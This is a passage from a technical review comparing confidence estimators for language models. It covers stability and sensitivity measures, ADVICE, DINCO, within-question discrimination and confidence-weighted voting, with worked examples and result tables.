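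Averaging the ranks gives a different order. In this calculation, which is not in the paper and uses the published two-decimal figures with tied estimators sharing a rank, P(IK) averages 5.06, level with the hidden score and behind the attention score (4.71), Platt scaling (4.73) and Calib1 (4.83). The differences are small enough for rounding to matter. The attention score comes first even though its AUROC never exceeds 0.61 on any dataset, so this average is a poor guide for choosing an estimator. A-STB, prompt robustness and, in practice, ECE all favour scores that hardly change.

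### Scores that hardly move

The attention and hidden scores, for example, each use a fitted curve to convert a single number into a confidence. When that number is only weakly related to correctness, the best-fitting curve is almost flat, and every answer gets a confidence close to the share of correct answers in the training set. Across the four datasets, the two estimators have AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.61 and ECEs between 0.02 and 0.05, close to those of the fixed score in the simulation. Their A-SST is therefore low because the signal is weak, whether or not it comes partly from the answer.

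Calib1, a small text classifier, receives the text of the answer but not the state of the model that produced it. To score "Convex" below "Concave", it would need to have learned something about lenses from its own training. Xia and colleagues suggest another reason: a one- or two-word answer contributes little to the classifier's representation of the whole text. Longer answers would help if they are right, but not if the classifier lacks the facts.

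Boosted probability uses the answer's tokens, yet its A-SST is between 0.01 and 0.07. In the published examples, nearly all its scores lie between 0.97 and 1.00, so they can't differ by much. The small differences are evidently still informative, because its AUROC of 0.86 on PopQA is the second highest. Platt scaling's scores are compressed too, so for both methods A-SST mostly measures the width of the score range.

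### Scores that react to wording as well as meaning

Sequence likelihood has an A-SST of 0.16 to 0.20 and an A-STB of only 0.92 to 0.94. Its stability is low because it depends on the exact string. Xia and colleagues attribute its limited sensitivity to sampling. A model seldom generates a string to which it assigns low probability, so most of the ten sampled answers have high likelihood whatever they mean, which keeps their scores from being further apart.

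SAPLMA is the least stable of the ten on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and it ties with sequence likelihood for last place on SciQ. The internal state at the last token can reflect the meaning of the whole answer, but it also reflects which token came last. In the Cao Wei example, SAPLMA scored the right answer 0.00 in Latin letters and 0.92 in Chinese characters, and it scored the wrong answer 0.40. SAPLMA still has the highest AUROC on three of the four datasets, so an estimator can have a good pooled ranking even when its scores change a lot with wording.

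P(True) scores best on A-SST on every dataset except SciQ, where SAPLMA leads. Its A-STB of 0.94 to 0.97 is better than that of SAPLMA or sequence likelihood on every dataset except PopQA. The wording of the answer still affects the second query, but the score is not the probability of producing that wording. P(True) is still not trustworthy as a probability, since its ECE is between 0.15 and 0.35.

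Xia and colleagues conclude from this pattern that estimators are more sensitive when they use information closer to the generation of the answer. Access to the answer is necessary, as P(IK) shows, but not sufficient, since boosted probability, Calib1 and verbalized confidence all have it and still have a low A-SST.

#### Eusebi and colleagues on the path through the layers

Xia and colleagues support their explanation by citing *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) as showing that a model encodes correctness step by step during generation. The paper supports a narrower claim. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions, for which the model only has to produce the letter A, B, C or D. They followed the computation through the network's layers at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated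 anything.

Each layer adds an update to a running vector, so the computation traces a path. Eusebi and colleagues describe that path with eleven quantities per layer, such as the relative size of the update and whether it reinforces or opposes the sum so far. They use these quantities and the probability of the chosen letter in a sparse logistic regression to predict errors. They tested nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five datasets of 10,000 questions each.

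The measure is the average error rate as a system answers a growing share of the questions, starting with those it is most confident about, so lower is better. The new score beat the letter's probability alone in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where the average error rate fell from 50.5% to 28.7%. Even when a right and a wrong prediction both had a probability of about 0.97, their paths differed, and in the wrong one the running vector already pointed in its final direction in the early layers.

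The internal state therefore contains information about correctness that the output probability does not show. But the order of layers is not the order of generated tokens. The study also produced only one score per question, for the letter the model chose, so it could not compare two answers to the same question. The method uses the last token of the prompt, and in that respect it is closer to P(IK) than to SAPLMA. It also needs separate fitting for each model and task, and in preliminary trials on datasets left out of the fitting, it beat the letter's probability only sometimes.

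### Verbalized confidence that ignores the answer

Verbalized confidence has an A-SST of only 0.03 to 0.08, even though its prompt includes the answer. The PopQA figures suggest that this is because models state nearly the same confidence for every answer. A model that always stated 95% confidence and got 34% of its answers right would have an ECE of 0.95 − 0.34 = 0.61 and a Brier score of 0.60. The published averages are 0.61 and 0.59. Real models do vary their stated confidence a little, as the AUROC of 0.66 implies.

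Stated confidence can also change for the wrong reason, such as the wording of the prompt. For a question about titanium, Mistral's largest model gave equivalent answers under ten versions of the answering instruction, but its confidence was 1.00 five times and 0.00 five times. Xia and colleagues also reworded the request for a confidence, for instance by asking for "certainty" or for a phrase instead of a number. Across seven versions, the average standard deviation was 0.087, larger than the estimator's average A-SST of 0.057. The form of the request may therefore affect the score more than the meaning of the answer does, though the comparison is rough because the two figures are calculated differently.

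Seo, Lim and Kim provide independent evidence in *ADVICE* (2025, later published in the ACL 2026 proceedings). They presented a model with one question and many candidate answers, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible confidence level, such as the digits 0 to 9. They then compared these distributions for every pair of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that do not overlap.

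For two small models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, most divergences were close to 0 on all three datasets. This alone does not prove that the estimators are faulty, because two wrong answers may deserve the same confidence. Some pairs of trivia answers could also be rewordings of one answer, since the candidates were the model's own samples with duplicates removed.

A second test by Seo and colleagues avoids both objections. They replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens and asked the model for its confidence again. The confidence stayed high, though it should have dropped if it were based on the answer.

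#### Training on pairs of answers

Seo and colleagues then trained models to take the answer into account. They began with 4,000 trivia questions, kept those that the model answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. This left between 1,000 and 2,000 pairs per model. Let μ₊ be the average confidence in the right answer, μ₋ the average confidence in the wrong one, and D the divergence between the two distributions. Besides a term that preserves the model's ability to answer, the training minimises the sum of

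- max(0, 0.6 − D), which pushes the two distributions apart,
- max(0, 1 − (μ₊ − μ₋)), which pushes the right answer's confidence above the wrong one's,
- |1 − (μ₊ + μ₋)|, which makes the two confidences add up to 1.

The divergence term has the same flaw as A-SST. Seo and colleagues note that a model could satisfy the divergence term by giving the wrong answer more confidence, and they added the second term to prevent this.

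The next table shows results for MMLU, which was not used in training. ConfTuner, a rival method, fine-tunes a model on a version of the Brier score, without contrasting pairs.

| Model | ECE: untrained | ADVICE | ConfTuner | AUROC: untrained | ADVICE | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
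| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Training on pairs raised the AUROC from chance to well above chance and hardly changed answer accuracy. After training, confidence also fell when padding replaced the answer. Seo and colleagues infer that ignoring the answer is a primary cause of overconfidence. The comparison with ConfTuner weakens that inference, because ConfTuner doesn't train on contrasts between answers, yet it had a higher AUROC than ADVICE in six of the nine combinations of three models and three datasets. Seo and colleagues also count 19 wins for ADVICE in 24 comparisons on unfamiliar datasets, but the averages in their table give 16.

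ADVICE targets a useful kind of sensitivity, in which confidence responds when the answer changes from wrong to right. It does not target stability. Its training pairs do not include two wordings of the same answer, so a model could also learn to react to wording.

### Dividing confidence among rival answers

A model that gives high confidence to any answer it is shown will give high confidence to answers that contradict each other. In the slides for their method, Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a model that is 90% confident that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 90% confident he was born in 1990. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes the same problem, where a model states 100% confidence in one answer and 95% in a different one.

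Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use the excess to correct the score. Their method, DINCO, has the model generate rival answers and asks for its confidence in each one separately. If c₀ is the confidence in the main answer and cᵢ the confidence in rival i, the normalized confidence is

c₀ / β, where β = max(1, c₀ + Σ cᵢ·uᵢ·kᵢ).

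An entailment classifier supplies both weights. The weight uᵢ is small if other rivals have the same meaning, and kᵢ is small if the rival does not contradict the main answer. If two different birth years each score 0.9, β is 1.8 and the normalized confidence in each is 0.5. If the second year scored only 0.05, β would be 1 and the confidence in the first would stay at 0.9.

DINCO then averages this value with the share of sampled answers that agree with the main one. If four out of five samples agreed on 1980, the final score would be (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65.

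The tests include two larger commercial models, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both are tested on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for such models.

| Estimator | GPT-4.1: ECE | AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Probability of the answer string | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
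| Normalized P(True) | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| DINCO | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

DINCO is much better calibrated than P(True) and ranks answers better, but the plain probability of the answer string has a slightly higher AUROC than DINCO for both models. In a separate test on TriviaQA with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, DINCO with only five samples and five rivals was better calibrated than agreement among as many as 100 samples.

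However, normalization does little for sensitivity. When the rivals all contradict one another, β is the same whichever answer counts as the main one. For example, if three answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, β is 2.0 and the normalized values are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The order is unchanged, and the gap between the first two shrinks from 0.30 to 0.15. Normalization does add information about the question, by showing that the model would accept several answers to it. It is the agreement share, the other half of DINCO, that can separate answers that P(True) scores alike.

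The method also depends on recognising rewordings. The ECE of normalized P(True) for the same Qwen model rose from 0.17 to 0.36 without the classifier's weights, because the total then included different wordings of one answer as if they were competing answers.

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes a variant that takes less compute, in which a single prompt makes the model list several guesses with a probability for each. Wang and Stengel-Eskin object that a model can make these probabilities add up to 1 by simple arithmetic, which hides the incoherence that DINCO uses. On SimpleQA, confidence scores from a prompt of this kind had an ECE of 0.34 for GPT-4.1 and 0.54 for Gemini.

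### Estimators based on agreement

Xia and colleagues excluded agreement methods because their measures already rely on several samples. But the formulas don't require this exclusion. An evaluator only needs a score for each answer, and the share of samples in the answer's meaning group can serve as that score.

This group-share score is stable, with an A-STB of exactly 1, because all answers in a group get the same number. With ten samples, the shares of unequal groups differ by at least 0.1, so if ε is below 0.1, the score fails the definition of sensitivity only when two groups are the same size. Such ties are common when a model is unsure. Four groups can all have different sizes (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10), but with five or more, at least two must be the same size.

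A-SST compares only the largest group with the smallest, so it is 0 only if all groups are the same size. GPT-4o answered the egg-cell question with "Ovary" in eight samples and "Fallopian tube" in two, so the group shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the A-SST is 0.6, more than double the average of any estimator in the study. If the eight samples had been the wrong answer, the A-SST would still be 0.6.

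A better reason to leave the method out of the comparison is that when one judge creates the groups for both the score and the evaluation, a perfect A-STB gives no information about the estimator. With a second judge, A-STB would mainly measure how often the two judges disagree about the groups.

CoCoA, as tested by Hobelsberger and colleagues, multiplies negative log-likelihood by dissimilarity, and a higher product means more uncertainty. The lens question can illustrate this with the published likelihoods and an invented count of eight samples that say "concave" in some form and two that say "Convex". In this example, dissimilarity is the share of the other nine samples that differ in meaning from the one being scored.

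| Answer | Likelihood | Negative log-likelihood | Dissimilarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Concave" | 0.82 | 0.20 | 2/9 | 0.04 |
| "Concave lens" | 0.59 | 0.53 | 2/9 | 0.12 |
| "Convex" | 0.59 | 0.53 | 8/9 | 0.47 |

The product separates "Concave lens" from "Convex", which likelihood alone could not do. The word "lens" now makes a difference of 0.07 instead of 0.33. Wording still affects CoCoA, but less as agreement grows. If the counts were reversed, the product would be 0.12 for "Convex" and 0.47 for "Concave lens", so a mistake that the model often repeats would look like the safer answer.

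### Model size and the reach of the results

Larger models did slightly better on stability, sensitivity and prompt robustness. To compare sizes fairly, Xia and colleagues standardised each estimator's results within a dataset and a model family. The improvement varied widely between estimators. For verbalized confidence, size generally helped stability and prompt robustness but had no consistent effect on sensitivity. P(IK) has an A-SST of 0 regardless of model size.

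The evidence for even this mild trend is thin. Llama and GPT contribute one model each, which cannot show a trend within a family. In the Mistral family, the two small models are reasoning models and the large one is not, so size and type change together. Only the three Qwen and three OLMo models allow a clean comparison of sizes. The finding that reasoning models behave much like the others has the same problem, since it rests on the two small Mistral models. Xia and colleagues think short factual questions require little reasoning.

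All the questions are in English and have short answers. A long answer can contain both right and wrong claims, and two long answers would rarely mean exactly the same thing, so they would be hard to group by meaning. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also found that P(True) could be badly overconfident in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are larger commercial models from 2025, but they did not measure A-STB or A-SST.

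Newer work also suggests that results for verbalized confidence depend on the setting. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's Claude rated its confidence repeatedly on the same question, the average standard deviation was 0.021 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.127 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On GPQA, differences as small as those behind an A-SST of 0.03 to 0.08 would be hard to distinguish from the variation between repeated ratings.

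Xia and colleagues obtained verbalized confidence by prompting alone. Developers can instead train it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines the answer's correctness with a Brier-style term for the stated confidence. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) notes recent claims that confidence trained this way outperforms separately trained estimators. Such a reward penalises high confidence in a wrong answer. It would discourage differences in confidence due to wording only indirectly, because they slightly worsen the Brier score.

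## Telling right from wrong answers to the same question

When a system samples several answers to a question and returns one, a confidence score helps only if right answers score higher than wrong answers to that question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, call this ability within-question discrimination. They take every pair of one right and one wrong answer to the same question and compute

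within-question discrimination = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all such pairs.

Unlike A-SST, within-question discrimination depends on whether the right or the wrong answer scores higher. Verbalized confidence had a perfect A-SST on the lens question, but its within-question discrimination was 0 because the wrong answer scored higher in every pair. The measure requires correctness labels, which A-SST does not, and it excludes questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

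A question-only score gives every answer to a question the same value, so it would get 0 under the published formula, which gives no credit for ties. It would get 0.5 if ties received half credit, as they do in AUROC. Taubenfeld and colleagues report 52.2% for a score that can only be 0 or 1. Such a score must tie often, which suggests that their calculation did not count ties as failures.

### Pooled and within-question AUROC

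*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the pooled and within-question results can diverge. In its example, a model gives ten answers to each of two questions. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten get a confidence score of 1. One answer to the second question is right, and all ten get a score of 0.

Pooling the answers gives ten right and ten wrong ones, which make 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, a right answer to the first question scores higher than a wrong answer to the second. In 18 pairs, both answers are to the same question and their scores tie. In the last pair, the right answer to the second question scores lower than the wrong answer to the first. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.9, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5.

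Zhou and colleagues calculate AUROC separately for each question that has both right and wrong answers, then average the results with equal weight. Taubenfeld and colleagues pair each right answer with each wrong answer to the same question and pool the pairs across questions, which gives more weight to evenly split questions. If each question has 30 answers, one with 15 right and 15 wrong contributes 225 pairs, while one with 29 right and one wrong contributes 29.

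Zhou and colleagues compare questions using a concordance index, the share of question pairs in which the question the model answers correctly more often also has the higher average score. They tested five open-weight reasoning models on 60 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. Their four scores measure how strongly the model favoured a few tokens at each step, averaged over the whole response. One of them, the logit gap, is the difference in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely.

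| Score | Within-question AUROC | Concordance between questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Maximum log-probability | 0.528 | 0.659 |

The scores were better at comparing questions than at comparing answers to the same question in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score, although the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only 34. Models also differed considerably. The logit gap had a within-question AUROC of 0.674 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 0.529 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

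Part of the advantage of comparisons between questions comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. These count in comparisons between questions but have no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare within a question. When Zhou and colleagues excluded them, the concordance of the logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and its lead over the within-question AUROC shrank to 0.051 (interval −0.007 to 0.112). The lead remained clear for negative entropy and maximum log-probability. The weak within-question results are therefore better established than the size of the lead.

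Pooling answers across questions hides this weakness almost completely. The logit gap scored the right answer higher in 58.3% of same-question pairs and 80.1% of different-question pairs, counting ties as half. Different-question pairs made up 99.05% of the total, so the pooled AUROC was 0.799. Ordering every same-question pair correctly, with nothing else changed, would have raised it only to about 0.803.

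#### Where in the response the information lies

The first 1,000 tokens of a response gave a concordance of 0.723 between questions, but a within-question AUROC of 0.500, which is chance level. The last 1,000 tokens gave a within-question AUROC of 0.626. Removing the final answer from those tokens barely changed the result, so the remaining tokens also contained information about correctness.

The scores also depended on the kind of token. The logit gap averaged 23.1 on tokens containing digits and 14.6 on word-like tokens, so a response with more numbers would tend to score higher regardless of its meaning. This is a likely source of instability, though Zhou and colleagues did not test reworded answers. When they gave word-like, structural, symbolic and digit tokens equal weight, within-question AUROC improved in four of the five models, by at most 0.023.

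### What each measure can detect

The earlier simulation, which spreads difficulty uniformly, lets us compare the measures directly. The following table adds some artificial scores to those in the paper. In the fourth row, for example, each answer's score is its question's p, plus 0.001 if the answer is right.

| Score | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC | A-SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
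| Oracle reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Question-only, p | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| p, plus 0.001 if right | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| p, plus 0.001 if wrong | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.001 |
| 1 − p, plus 0.001 if right | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| Random, 0 or 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Pooled AUROC does not distinguish the scores in the third, fourth and fifth rows, although one of them always rates a right answer highest and another always rates a wrong one highest. A-SST does not distinguish the fourth from the fifth either, and ranks both as worse than random numbers. Within-question AUROC separates them, but it is also perfect for the score in the sixth row, which is highest on the questions that the model is worst at. A system that used that score to decide which questions to answer would mostly choose those questions.

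Instability can lower within-question AUROC, but this metric does not measure stability either. On the egg-cell question, GPT-4o's wrong answer had a higher sequence likelihood than the four right answers with a full stop and a lower one than the other four, so the within-question AUROC was 0.5. Averaging the scores within each meaning group would make them perfectly stable, but the right answers would then score about 0.69, below the wrong answer's 0.75, and the AUROC would fall to 0.

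#### The correlation between A-SST and AUROC

Xia and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of 0.262 (interval 0.200 to 0.325) between A-SST and pooled AUROC. If there are no ties, the two measures rank about 63% of pairs of results in the same order. Stability correlated negatively with AUROC (−0.249), so the more stable estimators tended to be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Xia and colleagues take the weak correlation as evidence that A-SST measures something that existing grades do not. A-SST does measure a different quantity, but it also depends on the range of the scores and rises with random variation, and both would weaken the correlation. Since their AUROC is pooled across questions, the correlation gives little evidence about whether a high A-SST goes with good discrimination between answers to the same question. A direct test would calculate A-SST and within-question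 AUROC from the same sampled answers.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested whether confidence scores help a system choose an answer. The usual method, self-consistency, samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. Their version gives each response a weighted vote. If response i has confidence cᵢ, its weight is

exp(cᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/T),

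where T is a temperature that they fitted on a tenth of the data. A very high T gives nearly equal weights, which is an ordinary vote. A very low T gives almost all the weight to the response with the highest confidence.

Suppose three responses give answer A, with confidences of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and two give answer B, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.9. An ordinary majority vote chooses A. Weighting the votes by a softmax over the confidences, with temperature T, still chooses A at T = 1, with 52% of the weight, but chooses B at T = 0.2, with 76%.

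Halving both the scores and T leaves the weights unchanged, so a narrow range of scores is not a problem. P(True) scores had a narrow range in this experiment. Using the raw scores as weights saved 32% of samples, and fitting T raised the saving to 46%. Adding the same amount to every score for a question also leaves the weights unchanged, so nothing the scores reveal about the question's difficulty affects the vote.

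The experiment covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, with 2 to 123 billion parameters. The four datasets were GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), MMLU-Pro, and Big-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks). The table shows averages for ten responses per question. Taubenfeld and colleagues calculated ECE and Brier scores after recalibrating each estimator with one fitted parameter. "Samples saved" compares the ten responses with the number an ordinary vote needed for the same accuracy.

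| Estimator | ECE | Brier | Within-question discrimination | Samples saved | Relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 0.187 | 52.2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Verbalized, 0–100 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 56.1% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.090 | 0.192 | 59.0% | 31% | 0.8% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 0.182 | 62.3% | 46% | 1.1% |

With P(True), ten weighted votes were as accurate as 18.6 ordinary ones. The estimator with the lowest ECE was the least useful for voting.

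Ranking the four estimators by within-question discrimination gives the same order as ranking them by samples saved. Ranking by ECE matches that order on only two of the six possible pairs, and ranking by Brier score on three, no better than chance. This supports the argument for within-question discrimination, but with only four estimators, a random order would match one time in 24. P(True) was also second best on both calibration measures, so good calibration does not rule out usefulness. The comparison does not include pooled AUROC.

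The relationship between within-question discrimination and benefit is weaker across datasets. Averaging the published results for P(True) over the nine models gives a within-question discrimination of 67.7% on GSM8K and 64.2% on MATH, the two highest values. Yet of the four datasets, GSM8K had the smallest gain in accuracy, at 0.6%, and MATH had the smallest reduction in samples, at 34%. GSM8K's gain was probably small because its problems are elementary, so an ordinary vote makes few mistakes on them. The measure seems better suited to comparing estimators on the same task than to predicting how much a task will benefit.

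Zhou and colleagues give an example in which perfect discrimination does not help. Four of five responses give the same wrong answer, each with a weight of 1, and the fifth gives the right answer with a weight of 2. The right response scores higher than each wrong one, but the wrong answer wins the weighted vote 4 to 2.

Relying on the highest score alone would solve this case but is less accurate on average. When Taubenfeld and colleagues returned the response with the highest P(True) out of ten, accuracy was 4.5% lower, in relative terms, than with an ordinary vote. With five samples, it was 1.9% lower. One wrong response with a very high score is enough to cause a mistake, and more samples make such a response more likely.

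Zhou and colleagues also tested weighted voting, with weights based on the rank of each response's logit gap over its last 500 tokens. With 256 responses per question, average accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.7%. Four of the five models improved, all except GPT-OSS-20B, which also had the lowest within-question AUROC.

The studies by Taubenfeld and colleagues and by Xia and colleagues have three kinds of estimator in common. P(True) ranks first, followed by sequence likelihood and then verbalized confidence, on both within-question discrimination and average A-SST. A-SST may therefore be a rough guide to which estimators can help choose an answer. But two rankings of three estimators would match by chance one time in six, and one study used short factual answers while the other used long chains of reasoning.

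*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports a higher result for verbalized confidence, an AUROC of 0.74 over nine benchmarks and four models, from comparisons that hold difficulty constant. Questions of equal difficulty can still differ in other ways, so this control can be weaker than comparing answers to the same question. Still, the result suggests that verbalized confidence can exceed the 56.1% above.

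### When a measure without labels is useful

Among the cases where correctness labels are unreliable, a measure that doesn't use labels is best suited to questions whose answers change over time. Two names for the same person still mean the same thing even if the label for "Who is the world chess champion?" goes out of date.

Ambiguous questions are a worse fit for A-SST, because answers based on different readings may both be right. The labels are therefore least reliable where a high A-SST is hardest to interpret. Stability avoids this problem because it compares only answers with the same meaning.

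A check without labels can also rule out an estimator for ranking answers to the same question. If the estimator gives all of those answers the same score, its within-question AUROC must be 0.5, whichever answers are right. Different scores don't show that the estimator ranks answers correctly, since it may score wrong answers above right ones.

Checking whether a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong answers to the same question takes fewer labels than a full evaluation. If a developer labels one right and one wrong answer to each of 200 questions, and the true within-question discrimination is 0.62, the standard error is about 0.034, so the estimate would normally be well above chance. A weaker estimator with a true value of 0.53 would need about 1,100 questions to be two standard errors above chance. Either way, the developer would have to label some extra answers to find the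 pairs.

### What each use requires

Xia and colleagues recommend different properties for different uses, based on the nature of each task. Their experiments measure these properties, but not how well a system performs when it relies on them.

#### Declining to answer

For systems that answer users directly, Xia and colleagues prioritize prompt robustness, so that a system does not answer under one wording of its instructions and decline under another. This consistency is desirable, but a system can consistently decline the wrong questions. The attention score has a prompt robustness of 0.99 on all four datasets but an AUROC of at most 0.61. Across estimators and models, the correlation between prompt robustness and AUROC is −0.330, so the most robust estimator would often be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

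A system that produces one answer per question mainly needs to compare confidence across answers to different questions, and pooled AUROC measures this. If the system declines to answer when confidence is below a fixed threshold, it also needs good calibration near that threshold. Stability matters because adding or removing a full stop should not change whether the user sees an answer.

ECE alone cannot be sufficient even when prompts are fixed and answers vary little, although Xia and colleagues also suggest that calibration metrics are sufficient in that case. In their own simulation, the fixed score of 0.5 has an ECE of 0 but cannot help a system decide which questions to decline.

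#### Choosing among sampled answers

Xia and colleagues recommend stability and sensitivity for telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Some sensitivity is necessary, since equal scores cannot favour any answer, but the right answers must also score higher than the wrong ones. Within-question discrimination tests this directly, and the voting experiments are the best evidence that it matters in practice. Those experiments also show that an estimator has to improve on an ordinary vote, a baseline that Xia and colleagues omit from their comparison.

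Calibration is less important, since the fitted temperature can adjust the scale of the scores.

#### Passing a question to a stronger model

Xia and colleagues recommend sensitivity for this use, but a related experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that a system can get much of the benefit without it. Their system drew more responses to difficult questions instead of switching models. It kept sampling until 32 responses had a high enough logit gap over their first 1,000 tokens, or until it had drawn 256 responses in total.

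This used 82.4% fewer tokens than always drawing 256 responses, and accuracy fell by 0.17 to 0.33 percentage points, depending on the voting method. Part of the saving may come from drawing fewer responses, since the median question needed only 32. The score was still good enough to direct the extra computation, even though it was no better than chance at telling right from wrong answers to the same question.

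If the weaker model has already answered, a score for that particular answer can help decide whether to pass the question to the stronger model. The decision also depends on how well the stronger model would do. Suppose the weaker model is right 20% of the time on each of two questions, and the stronger one is right 90% of the time on the first and 25% on the second. Confidence in the weaker model's answers could be perfectly calibrated and still not show that only the first question is worth passing on. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) draws a related distinction between a model's confidence and how difficult a problem is for many different solvers.

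#### Weighing several models' answers

For systems that combine several models, Xia and colleagues recommend a balance of prompt robustness, stability and sensitivity. Such systems also need scores that mean the same thing for each model, which this recommendation leaves out. Suppose one model gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and is right 60% of the time, while another gives 0.70 and is right 80% of the time. A vote weighted by confidence would favour the less accurate model whenever they disagree.

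The scale of confidence scores differs between models. Zhou and colleagues had to set the threshold for the same logit-gap score at 10.0 for GPT-OSS-20B and 19.0 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Tests of within-question discrimination on each model's own answers would not reveal this mismatch, because they never compare scores across models. Calibrating each model separately would address it, so calibration matters more when comparing scores across models than when one model votes on its own answers.
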